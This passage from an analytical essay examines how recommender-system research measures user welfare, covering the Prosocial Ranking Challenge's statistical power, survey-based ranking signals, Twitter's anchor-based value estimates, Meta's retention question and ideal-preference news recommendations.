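where *B* is the average of six bridging qualities, *M* is an average for rhetoric such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and *T* is an average for insults, threats and other toxic content. A post with *B* = 0.6, *M* = 0.4 and *T* = 0.2 scores 0.3, and ranks below a duller post with *B* = 0.4 and no hostility. Posts moved by about 30% of the length of the list on average, or 15 places in a list of 50.

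The other three algorithms came from a competition with academic judges. *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that contradicted party stereotypes, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California. *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted would interest both Republicans and Democrats. *Add News* inserted stories from 95 reliable news outlets, which made up at most 15% of the feed.

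The team measured well-being with the WHO-5, a questionnaire that asks how often in the past two weeks people have felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and found their daily life interesting. These questions are closer to affect than to life evaluation. Adding up the answers assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, which Bond and Lang dispute. But the measure did not depend on what people clicked on. The trial's registration (Beknazar-Yuzbashev 2024, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*) listed mental health as the first of ten primary outcomes and gave the five questions word for word, so the team could not later pick whichever well-being question made the algorithms look best.

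Four of the five algorithms aimed to reduce *affective polarisation* (warmth towards one's own party combined with coldness towards the other), and the fifth, *Add News*, aimed to make people better informed. The trial tested whether replacing the platforms' usual rankings with these five made users feel better or worse. Because none of them had well-being as its main goal, the trial provides little evidence of how much a feed built to improve well-being could achieve.

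### What changed and what didn't

The table gives effects in standard deviations (SD), with an asterisk where p is below 0.05. *Reported experience* comes from asking participants whether, on each platform, they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively, or seen content they thought bad for the world. A lower score means a worse experience.

| Algorithm | Polarisation | Reported experience | Well-being |
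|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | 0.003 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | 0.013 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

Stray and colleagues emphasise the fall in polarisation, which included a 1.5-point drop in the gap between people's ratings of the two parties on a 100-point scale. The evidence for this fall is weaker than the evidence that users' experience got worse. A strict correction for ten primary outcomes would require a p-value below 0.005. The p-value is about 0.002 for reported experience and about 0.02 for polarisation, so only the first result meets this standard. The 1.5-point drop, taken alone, isn't significant even at the usual threshold of 0.05.

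Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. These are changes of roughly 7% to 11%, because the averages were so low to begin with. The increase on X suggests that its usual ranking doesn't maximise time spent, at least on a computer.

The results for *Challenging Stereotypes* show how engagement can mislead. People who received it liked, shared and otherwise interacted with posts about 11% more across the three platforms, yet reported worse experiences. A company that looked only at interactions would have counted the algorithm as a success. This resembles the moreish feed in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, although the cause could be different. Stray and colleagues mention that content contradicting people's preconceptions can be unpleasant, and that the algorithm may have removed posts from accounts that users valued.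 *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own account, adds that nobody had properly tested the algorithms on users beforehand.

It is less clear whether a worse experience on the platform means lower welfare. Somebody who reads more news about the opposing party may find it depressing but be glad to have read it. The experience questions are also partly about the world rather than the user, who might see something she considers bad for the world without being worse off herself. The WHO-5 better measures how she is doing, but the posts in a feed only slightly influence how well she sleeps or how cheerful she feels. Stray and colleagues note that changes in an algorithm tend to affect answers to questions about recent experiences more readily than answers to broader questions. If so, a platform could use questions about recent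 experiences to detect harm early, but it would need other evidence that the changes it detects matter to people's lives.

### Which effects could the trial have missed?

The estimated effect of all five algorithms together on well-being was −0.003 SD, with a standard error of 0.019 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.040 to 0.034. Stray and colleagues write that they found no effects on well-being, but the interval includes harms and benefits slightly larger than the fall in polarisation they report. Whether this matters depends on the trial's *statistical power*, the probability that it would detect an effect of a given size if the effect were real.

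Power depends mainly on how many people answer. If a researcher compares two groups in a single survey, the standard error of the difference in SD is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{treated}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{control}}}}$$

and the smallest effect she has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% threshold, is about 2.8 times this. An appendix by Allcott and colleagues lists earlier randomised studies of Facebook, including one in which 86 students posted more or fewer status updates for a week and then reported their well-being. With 43 people in each group, a study of that size could reliably detect only effects of 0.60 SD or more, which is over six times the effect of leaving Facebook for four weeks. A null result from it would say almost nothing.

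The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was far bigger, but the number of participants takes some working out. The paper gives the total as 9,386, whereas the groups in its main table add up to 9,709:

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Control | 2,729 |
| Uprank Bridging | 1,312 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | 1,400 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | 1,391 |
| Diverse Approval | 1,433 |
| Add News | 1,444 |
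| Total | 9,709 |

The supplement explains nearly all of the difference. It reports extension data for 9,709 people and a count of 9,701 who kept the extension for at least a week. The final sample is the 9,386 of those 9,701 who also completed the first survey. The table of groups therefore seems to include 323 people outside that sample. A gap of 8 remains between 9,709 and 9,701. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusions.

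The loss of survey answers matters much more. The team received 5,700 responses to the survey before the November election and only 3,739 to the one before the January inauguration. The registration had planned for about 15,000 participants at the start and at most 12,000 at the end, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev left the field for the minimum detectable effect blank. If people in each group were equally likely to respond, about 28% of the answers came from the control group. A comparison based on one survey would then have had the following power:

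| Answers | Control | Treated | Smallest effect with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,386 (everyone in the final sample) | 2,638 | 6,748 | 0.06 SD |
| 5,700 (before the election) | 1,602 | 4,098 | 0.08 SD |
| 3,739 (before the inauguration) | 1,051 | 2,688 | 0.10 SD |

These figures may be slightly optimistic. According to the supplement, 53% of the final sample, or about 5,000 people, answered at least one of the two later surveys, so some of the 5,700 responses must have come from outside that sample. Using the last survey alone, the trial would have had about a 70% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09 SD, the size found in the first deactivation experiment, and less than a 40% chance of detecting one of 0.06 SD.

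The actual analysis could detect smaller effects because it compared each person with their own earlier answers and combined both later surveys. Comparing people with themselves removes most of the lasting differences between cheerful and gloomy people, which otherwise hide small effects. With a standard error of 0.019, the trial could detect an effect of 0.053 SD with 80% power. For a single algorithm, the standard error is about 0.028 and the effect detectable with the same power is 0.078 SD.

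| True effect on well-being | Chance of detection, all five algorithms | Chance of detection, one algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 SD | 18% | 11% |
| 0.03 SD | 35% | 19% |
| 0.04 SD | 56% | 30% |
| 0.06 SD | 88% | 57% |
| 0.09 SD | over 99% | 90% |

The trial would probably have detected an average improvement in well-being across the algorithms as large as the one from leaving Facebook in either experiment, but it could easily have missed an effect as large as the one it found on polarisation. It was even less able to detect differences between the algorithms, so the small differences in the well-being column mean very little. The researchers also asked people in the feed whether reading it made them angry, sad or disgusted. They got only 2,297 answers, and the estimate of −0.016 had a standard error of 0.282, which is too imprecise to show whether the algorithms changed people's mood while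 they were reading.

### How large an effect to expect

The extension was unlikely to have as large an effect as deactivation, because it affected only a small part of the time people spent online. It worked only in desktop browsers, where participants spent an average of roughly 10 minutes a day on the three sites. More than half of them said they used social media for over 90 minutes a day in total, so much of their use was presumably on phones, where the feeds stayed the same.

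Removing an hour of Facebook a day raised well-being by 0.09 SD. If the effect is proportional to time, removing 10 minutes would raise it by roughly 0.015 SD, which the trial would have had only about a 12% chance of detecting. Re-ranking the posts seen in those 10 minutes should normally have a smaller effect than removing them. Nobody knows whether the effect is proportional, since a few hostile posts may do more damage than an hour of holiday photographs. But without a reason to think re-ranking has a larger effect than this estimate, the null result is roughly what one would expect even if the ranking of posts matters a great deal.

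The timing of the surveys made a small effect even harder to find. *Challenging Stereotypes*, *Diverse Approval* and *Add News* began to change Facebook feeds on 21 October 2024, and the first of the two later surveys opened on 29 October. The WHO-5 asks about the past two weeks, so for someone who answered on the first day, nearly half of that period came before the feed changed. This survey also received more responses than the last one. By the last survey, participants had received the new rankings for about three to four months, which is probably long enough for any novelty to wear off.

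Dropout could also have biased the result. Stray and colleagues found that the treated and control groups answered the later surveys at nearly identical rates, and that respondents in both groups were similar in characteristics such as age, income and earlier polarisation.

### Who can run a large enough trial

Outside researchers would struggle to run a much bigger version. Stray and colleagues spent more than $400,000 to recruit 9,386 participants from over 250,000 people who started a screening survey. They believe they used most of the people American market research firms could supply for several weeks, so a larger budget might not have sped up recruitment.

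The trial also collected far more data on behaviour than on welfare. The extension recorded 84 million likes, shares and other actions, while the well-being analysis uses 12,727 completed questionnaires, or one for every 6,600 actions. The extension recorded actions automatically, but participants had to stop to answer the questionnaire, and many didn't answer it.

A platform can run these experiments more easily because it can change the feed on phones as well as computers and doesn't need to persuade anyone to install software. To detect an effect of 0.03 SD with 80% power, it would need about 35,000 answers to a single survey, split equally between two feeds. Detecting an effect of 0.015 SD would take about 140,000. Those are small numbers for a company with hundreds of millions of users, though it would have to check that people on both feeds were equally willing to answer. Platforms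 already survey users inside their apps, but mostly about particular posts.

Outsiders can learn the results of such a trial only if the company cooperates or publishes them. Meta worked with academics on experiments around the 2020 election, including some that replaced the usual feed with a chronological one or removed reshared posts. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge didn't need a platform's cooperation, and its team says it will anonymise the data and release them publicly. Other researchers could then check the well-being estimate, or test whether it differs for people who spent more time on a computer.

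Even a very large trial of this kind would not measure the effect of changing everybody's feed at once if it assigned feeds to individuals. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects on polarisation if a whole platform adopted their algorithms, because users would share less divisive material and journalists and politicians would adapt what they post. Well-being might also respond differently when everybody's feed changes, just as the students in the TikTok study felt differently about leaving alone and leaving together. A platform could test this by randomly assigning feeds to whole communities of users who mostly follow one another.

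Several members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source system that would let users of Bluesky and related apps choose feeds of this kind. Because users will pick their own feeds, its designers would still need a randomised trial to learn whether any feed makes people better off.

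## Survey answers as the target of recommender systems

Platforms that want to rank by something other than engagement mostly ask users about single posts, because a questionnaire about the past two weeks can help them compare two feeds but not choose which of two videos to show next. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which were already using such questions. Users answer them for only a tiny share of the posts they see, so engineers train a model to predict the missing answers.

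### From a few answers to everyone's feed

Suppose a user has just watched a video about mending a bicycle.

1. The platform asks "Was this video worth your time?" after a small random sample of views, including hers. She answers "mostly".
2. Engineers train a model to predict answers like hers from data the platform has about every view, such as how long people watched and whether they liked the video.
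3. The model predicts an answer for each user and each post the platform could show, including users who have never seen the question.
4. The ranking formula multiplies this prediction by a weight and adds it to the predicted clicks, likes and viewing time.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), a paper on video ranking, treats questionnaire answers as a direct reflection of "the user's true satisfaction". But much of the information about that satisfaction can be lost before it affects the ranking.

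Sampling views at random has an advantage over counting likes, because a small fraction of users often produces most of the likes. But users can ignore the survey question. Someone watching on autopilot who swipes it away leaves no answer about the kind of viewing the platform most needs to know about. Researchers can give extra weight to answers from groups that rarely respond, but this helps only if the people who ignore the question feel much the same as people of similar age and habits who answer it.

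The question also covers only one post at a time, so it can miss an evening wasted on 300 videos that were each worth half a minute. Platform staff at the workshop said that "worth your time" is a low bar, and that it is hard to get people to choose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three levels of praise in between. Staff had also found that people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry.

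Wording changes the answers, so a company can look for wording that gives the answers it wants. Several platforms have tested different questions to find ones whose answers correlated with quality scores they already used. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform could use an innocuous question found this way to justify a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation. If so, using the answers to confirm those measures would be circular validation, with quality scores in place of clicks.

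Predicting survey answers probably loses the most information. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which is still useful. If both follow bell curves, the 10% of posts with the highest predictions will have actual answers about 0.35 SD above average, compared with 1.75 SD for a perfect model. However, the model may predict only the less important part of an answer. Suppose people find posts worth their time because the posts amuse them or teach them something, and they click "like" when amused but leave no trace in the data when they learn. The model will then predict amusement, and ranking by its predictions will make the feed funnier but no more instructive, even though users' answers honestly reflected both.

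Platforms were still developing this approach in 2026. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that predicts users' survey answers about Facebook's short videos. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), Meta asks users how well a video matches their interests. To generalise from these answers, which Meta (2026) calls extremely sparse, the model also uses existing predictions of users' actions as inputs. If these predictions were the only inputs, two videos with the same predicted actions would get the same predicted answer, whatever users thought of them. The survey could then improve the ranking only by changing how much each predicted action counts.

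### Inferring value from an anchor

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) tried to estimate what users value without surveying them. They studied Twitter notifications, such as an alert that somebody has tweeted after a long silence. For each notification, a variable *V* is 1 if the user values it and 0 if she doesn't. Twitter can't observe *V*, but it can observe whether she clicks, lingers, replies or retweets. The aim is to estimate the probability that *V* = 1 given all of this behaviour.

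As with the canteen's crisps, behaviour alone can't supply this probability. Milli and colleagues therefore make an assumption about one behaviour, which they call the *anchor*. Twitter users could press "See less often" on a notification, and the researchers assume that nobody presses it on a notification she values. Let *A* = 1 mean that she pressed it, and let *b* be some other behaviour, such as a retweet. Since every press falls on an unvalued notification,

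$$P(V=0 \mid b) = \frac{P(A=1 \mid b)}{P(A=1 \mid V=0,\, b)}$$

The numerator is how often people press the button on notifications they also retweeted, which Twitter can count. The denominator is how often they press it on retweeted notifications they don't value, which the method can only estimate with further assumptions.

Milli and colleagues assume that people press the button at different rates on valued and unvalued notifications, that pressing it doesn't affect any of the other behaviours, and that a press is equally strong evidence whatever the user did beforehand. They also assume that users value half of all notifications, but say this choice matters little because it mainly rescales the results. To estimate how often people click on notifications they don't value, they use notifications that Twitter sent at random and assume that nobody valued any of them.

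In an invented example, users receive 100,000 notifications and are assumed not to value 50,000 of them. They press "See less often" 1,000 times, so each press represents 50 unvalued notifications. Users click on 20,000 notifications and press the button on 280 of these. At 50 per press, 14,000 of the clicked notifications are unvalued, so a click lowers the estimated chance that a notification is valued from 50% to 30%.

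One version of the Twitter model gave this kind of result. Milli and colleagues found that people were more likely to press the button after clicking, probably because they wanted to see what a notification was about before judging it. Their full model allows for this. If people click on 14% of random notifications, they also click on 7,000 of the 50,000 unvalued ones. Each press after a click then represents only 25 unvalued notifications, and a clicked notification has a 65% chance of being valued. If users retweet 1,000 of the clicked notifications and press the button on 2 of those, about 50 of the 1,000 are unvalued, so a retweeted notification has a 95% chance of being valued.

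These are some of the estimates from three days of real Twitter data:

| Behaviour | Chance of value, ignoring that people click before pressing | Chance of value, full model |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watch a video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Reply | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Favourite | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweet | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Linger over 20 seconds | 0.296 | 0.991 |

The full model also gave a probability of −0.072 for users who turned notifications off altogether, which the researchers rounded up to 0. The method can produce negative probabilities when its assumptions about which behaviours are independent don't hold, so this result is a sign that those assumptions are not quite right.

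The anchor could be wrong in two ways. Users might press "See less often" on tweets they value because they get too many notifications. More worryingly for welfare, they may rarely press it on things that hook them. Suppose users linger on 1,000 notifications and press the button on 2 of them. If each press stands for 25 notifications they don't value, the model estimates that they value 95%. But if hooked users press it only once for every 250 notifications they don't value, the correct figure is 50%. Twitter would record 2 presses in both cases, so the high score for lingering could mean either that people value what holds their attention or that they seldom press the button when they are hooked.

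The estimate for clicks has a different weakness. In the full model, the anchor drops out of it, leaving

$$P(V=1 \mid \text{click}) = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\times\frac{\text{click rate on random notifications}}{\text{click rate on the algorithm's notifications}}$$

With click rates of 14% and 20%, this gives the 65% in the example. If engineers raised the algorithm's click rate from 20% to 28%, the estimate would rise to 75%, even if all the extra clicks came from clickbait. Milli and colleagues warn that an algorithm built to attract clicks may increase them for reasons other than value, and that their estimate from random notifications is rough and should be interpreted with care.

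They also set out five kinds of evidence that a measure of value needs, taken from a standard handbook on psychological testing:

- The behaviours on the platform are rich enough to capture value.
- Users do them for the reasons the model assumes. Some people favourite a tweet only to bookmark it or to end a conversation.
- The estimates relate to each other as theory predicts.
- They agree with outside measures, such as surveys about what users value.
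- Ranking by them has good consequences. If more users complain or quit, something is wrong with the measure.

Using survey answers as the target is a higher standard than usual. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) criticise recommender research for still treating behaviour as truth and testing models on whether they find items that users found in the past.

Milli and colleagues tested only the third kind of evidence. They expected every behaviour except turning notifications off to make value more likely, and they rejected the version of the model that contradicted this. They had a good independent reason for the correction, since people do click on a notification before pressing the button to turn notifications off. But the test could hardly have shown that clicking on notifications is a bad sign, because they treated that result as a fault in the model.

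### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) later compared Twitter's ranking with users' own answers in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets in their usual feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from. One question asked whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like the one they were rating.

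The table compares the engagement feed with the chronological one. All the differences are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
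| Wanting such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for them, so engagement contains some information about what people want. But this preference is small compared with the algorithm's effect on use. In a long-running Twitter experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, people with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. For political tweets, the algorithm did worse than showing the latest ones.

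Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and more happiness. It also had fewer partisan and hostile tweets, but mainly because it removed tweets from the other side. It showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side. A feed that followed people's answers could therefore show them less of what their opponents think without reducing the hostility they see from their allies.

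This differs from the Facebook audit, where people's considered answers showed less bias against other races and religions than the feed did. Preferring one's own political side may be more deliberate than reflexive. The increased exposure to the reader's own side might also be avoidable. Many tweets tied because users could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent", and the increase disappeared when the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility.

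The analysis of the third feed was exploratory. The feed drew on only twenty tweets, which may have included few civil ones from the other side. It also used people's actual survey answers, whereas a platform would have to predict nearly all of them. If the predicted and actual answers had a correlation of around 0.2, the platform would lose much of the benefit.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, published in August 2026, offers a possible reason why engagement and stated preferences differ. It finds that the feed on X (formerly Twitter) amplifies engaging content that conflicts with many users' values, especially those of Democrats. It suggests that Democrats reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm then shows them more of those posts. Stanford (2026) reports that users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with than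 with content they found palatable. The researchers have not yet tested this explanation causally. If it is right, replies to posts in the feed often signal disagreement, whereas the anchor model estimated a 93% chance that a user values a notification she replies to. Notifications in 2021 may have been different, but a designer shouldn't assume that the older estimate still applies.

### A question about coming back

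*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Meta researchers, proposes a survey question with a different aim. The researchers asked people who had just seen a video how likely they were "to return to [platform] to view more posts like this", and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. Other users answered one of two more familiar questions: whether the video was worth their time, or how well it matched their interests.

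Bakhshi and colleagues interviewed eight people to check that they understood the survey question, adjusted for differences between people who answered and people who didn't, and showed the question after skipped videos as well as watched ones. Answers overlapped little with likes, shares and other engagement, so the question seems to provide information that those signals don't.

They then tested which question best predicted *retention*, meaning whether users come back after a given time. They counted a user as retained if she watched more than a minimal number of recommended videos the next day. The baseline model used data on her past 28 days of use, her activity that day and the video itself. The table shows how much adding each answer improved the predictions. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random user who came back than to a random user who didn't.

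| Survey answer added | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Matches interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. People answering it predict their own behaviour, and the test measures whether they predict it correctly. This is a sound way to validate a predictor of return visits, but it doesn't show whether the visits are good for people. A tobacco company could find that asking smokers how likely they were to buy the same brand again predicted sales better than asking whether the last cigarette was worth it, and still learn nothing about whether smoking was good for them.

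Based on this comparison, a team that keeps the best predictor of return visits would drop the question about whether a video was worth a user's time, even though it is closer to welfare than the question about whether she will be back tomorrow. If return visits and welfare diverge, the team would be discarding the questions most likely to reveal this. Accurate answers to "worth your time" could still predict return visits poorly, because one good video may have little influence on whether somebody opens an app the next day. The question about returning might do better partly because it captures habit, since a person who opens the app every morning may answer "very likely" whatever she has just watched. The 28 days of past use should account for much of this, but not for users with little history, for whom the gain in AUC was largest.

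For the live experiment, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a user would say she was likely to return. Its inputs included predicted engagement, information about the content and signs of negative feedback. The platform moved a video up if the predicted probability was above 0.76 and down if below 0.38. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, or about one extra session in 3,300, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004% to 0.056%. Likes rose by 0.169%. Users also reported 1.36% less content and pressed "not interested" 2.6% less often.

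The fall in complaints is the best evidence here that users benefited, since people who see fewer videos they dislike are probably having a slightly better time. But the model used negative feedback as an input, so some fall was to be expected, and the experiment didn't measure how people felt afterwards.

The published version is more cautious than the preprint. Bakhshi and colleagues referred to "long-term user satisfaction" in the 2025 preprint's abstract, but in the 2026 published version they say that their results don't by themselves establish effects on users' longer-run value. They still kept the subtitle *Capturing Long-Term User Value in Recommendation Systems*.

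### Do people return to what is good for them?

There is a reasonable argument for using retention as a rough guide to welfare. A user may watch one more video on impulse, but to come back the next day she has to open the app again, perhaps after a night's sleep and some regret. In the mathematical model in *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), a user visits more often when the value she gets from recommendations is above a certain level, and less often when it is below, until she eventually leaves. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user opens the app only if she expects to gain from it. If these assumptions are right, a feed that people keep returning to can't be very bad for them.

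Experiments that Cunningham and colleagues collected give this some support, at least over long periods. Facebook removed some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users, which mainly let through more clickbait and pages full of adverts. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted trashy and tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising. People seem to tire of poor content slowly, so a 14-day test could have favoured the worse feed in both cases. This is a reason to doubt the tests of *Retentive Relevance* even as evidence about long-term retention.

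A longer trial wouldn't show why people return. Some may return out of habit, as the Facebook deactivation experiment suggested. Students who would pay to have everyone leave TikTok may open it daily because their friends are there. The mathematical models can't show the reason either, because they are built on the assumption that people visit for the value they get.

A platform could test whether people return to what serves them by first asking the same people whether a video was worth their time and whether it made them expect to return. Bakhshi and colleagues asked different people each question, so they can't identify the videos that make someone expect to return without being worth their time. The platform could then randomly give some users more of these videos, and others more of the videos that were worth people's time but didn't make them expect to return. If people return to what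 serves them, the first group should come back more often and do at least as well as the second on mood, sleep and their later judgement of the time they spent. If the first group comes back more often but does worse, retention is the wrong target.

Before the trial, the platform could also ask users whether they want to spend less time on the app, much as Odermatt and Stutzer distinguished smokers who wanted to quit from other smokers. If the extra visits came mainly from users who had wanted to cut down, that would suggest the visits were due to habit or temptation.

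Such a trial would need a much bigger change to the feed than the one Meta tested. An intervention that adds one session in 3,300 is unlikely to have a noticeable effect on well-being, and detecting an effect of even 0.001 SD would take about 31 million survey answers. The trial would also need to run longer than most studies do. In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), the team behind a news recommender built for research say they know of little or no published work on how long a change takes to affect users' experience or how long the effect lasts.

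Platforms can run large surveys. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to test a new ranking meant to encourage "meaningful social interactions". It compared users who had the new ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were equally large, the survey could reliably have detected an effect as small as about 0.02 standard deviations. Because such broad measures are hard to change, one platform at the workshop recommended asking about a whole session, which is broader than a single post but narrower than general well-being. Some platforms already do this when a user next opens the app. The answers could identify someone who found each of 300 videos worth watching but regretted the evening, though they would miss anyone who stopped using the app because of that regret.

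## Recommendations built on what people wish they had chosen

People who regret an evening on their feed may have known beforehand that they would rather watch something else, or nothing at all. A platform could try to learn what people wish they would choose, and recommend that. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built such a system for news articles in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, and tested it against one that predicted what people actually wanted to read.

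### Actual and ideal preferences for news

The researchers first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. For each article, participants answered two questions on a 100-point scale: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" They also said how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later.

Khambatta and colleagues set aside ten articles as possible recommendations, chosen for the size of the gap between people's actual and ideal ratings. For each of the ten, they trained one model to predict a person's actual rating and another to predict her ideal rating. The models used only her "read now" and "save for later" answers about the other 42 articles, so the system could estimate a new user's ideals without asking about them.

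The predictions were rough, typically off by about 30 points. The table shows how people in this first study rated the articles that the two systems would have recommended to them, in cases where the systems disagreed.

| Recommended article | Average actual rating | Average ideal rating |
|---|---|---|
| Picked for actual preference | 56.5 | 50.3 |
| Picked for ideal preference | 52.1 | 65.1 |

The second system scores about 4 points lower than the first on actual preference and about 15 points higher on ideal preference. With other articles, the drop in actual preference might be much larger.

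Personalisation also made little difference to how well the system served people's ideals. Giving everyone the article with the highest average ideal rating would have scored 65.1, compared with 68.3 for the personalised picks. For actual preferences, personalisation raised the score from 52.5 to 59.1. Khambatta and colleagues conclude that algorithms could nudge people towards "their own unique ideals", but for these ten articles, recommending the same one to everyone would have done nearly as well.

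In the main experiment, 6,488 new people gave their "read now" and "save for later" answers about the 42 articles. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive the article with their highest predicted actual rating, the one with their highest predicted ideal rating, or a random one. Both personalised systems beat the random picks on every measure. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people in the two personalised groups for whom the systems would have picked different articles. For example, the ideal system was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual system was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal.

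The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 to 7 unless another unit is given. The last column shows the differences converted to SD, using the published test statistics and assuming equal group sizes.

| Outcome | Actual system | Ideal system | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% | |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.26 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 | −0.18 |
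| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 | +0.25 |
| Expected it to make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 | +0.36 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 | +0.37 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 | +0.20 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 | +0.32 |
| Would pay for the service each month | $1.84 | $2.19 | +0.10 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 | +0.09 |

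Participants had to choose between reading the recommended article and reading a random one from the ten. In the ideal group, 60% chose the random article. The researchers then had everyone read the recommended article anyway, so that the later answers would not come only from people who had wanted to read it. The effects in the table did not differ significantly between people who had chosen the recommended article and people who had not.

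A hedonist could count this experiment against the ideal system, since people enjoyed its articles less, while someone who thinks welfare depends on reflective preferences would count it in the system's favour. The benefit to companies is less certain. The ideal system lost nearly a quarter of the clicks, and nobody checked whether people came back. The extra 35 cents a month is only what people said they would pay. Unlike the Facebook users who named a price for deactivating their accounts, these participants had no money at stake, and almost half of those in a pilot study had answered $0.

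### How independent were the outcome questions?

Participants in the main experiment never rated their ideal preferences, so when they said an article had left them better off, they could not have been trying to match an earlier answer about what they would ideally read. The outcome questions also led to a different conclusion than clicks did, so the result isn't circular in the way the hypothetical company survey was.

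People could still have matched their later answers to their earlier ones. Before reading, they said how much better off the recommendation would make them, and the ideal group was ahead by 0.69 points. After reading, it was ahead by 0.71, so the gap before reading was large enough to account for almost the whole effect on feeling better off. Perhaps people can tell from a headline how much an article will help them. But somebody who has just said that finance tips would do her good may also be reluctant to say minutes later that they didn't. Asking half of the participants only after they had read the article would show how much this reluctance matters.

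The questions may also overlap in meaning. People may share a rough idea of which articles are worthy and use it to answer both "would you ideally want to read this?" and "did this make you better off?" A model trained on answers to the first question would then score well on the second, even if its readers soon forgot what they had read. The effects in the table were largest on questions about being better off and having one's best interest at heart, and smallest on questions about paying for the service and using it again. This pattern is consistent with an overlap in meaning, though people could also benefit from an article without wanting to pay for more.

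Khambatta and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, and ten of the eleven came true. But they had based the predictions on the pilot study, which they also used in choosing their measures. If they dropped measures on which the ideal system had done badly, the remaining ones would favour it.

A more independent outcome for the finance article would be whether readers had made any changes to their finances a month later, and whether they were glad they had. An experiment could also provide recommendations for several weeks, since readers might welcome one worthy article but tire of a feed full of them.

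### Choosing in advance

Researchers can also look for reflective preferences in what people do. In a study of online DVD rentals that Khambatta and colleagues cite, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman found that customers kept documentaries and similar films longer than action films. Customers who rented a film they felt they should watch before one they simply wanted to watch were also more likely to return the two in the opposite order. People seemed to order worthy films intending to watch them later, then put off watching them.

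On this approach, a mistake is a departure from a person's earlier plan, so that person decides what counts as a mistake. But a customer who keeps a documentary for two weeks may still be following her plan and waiting for a free evening. Lyngs and colleagues also ask whether to judge what a user really wants from the most recent moment or from some average over the last day, week or year. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) suggests moving algorithms from "wants" towards "shoulds" by using behaviour over a longer period. That would give the user's plans more weight, but a designer would still have to choose the period.

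### Letting people correct their own choices

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let participants decide whether they had made a mistake. Their laboratory experiment with 110 people, mostly students, had three stages.

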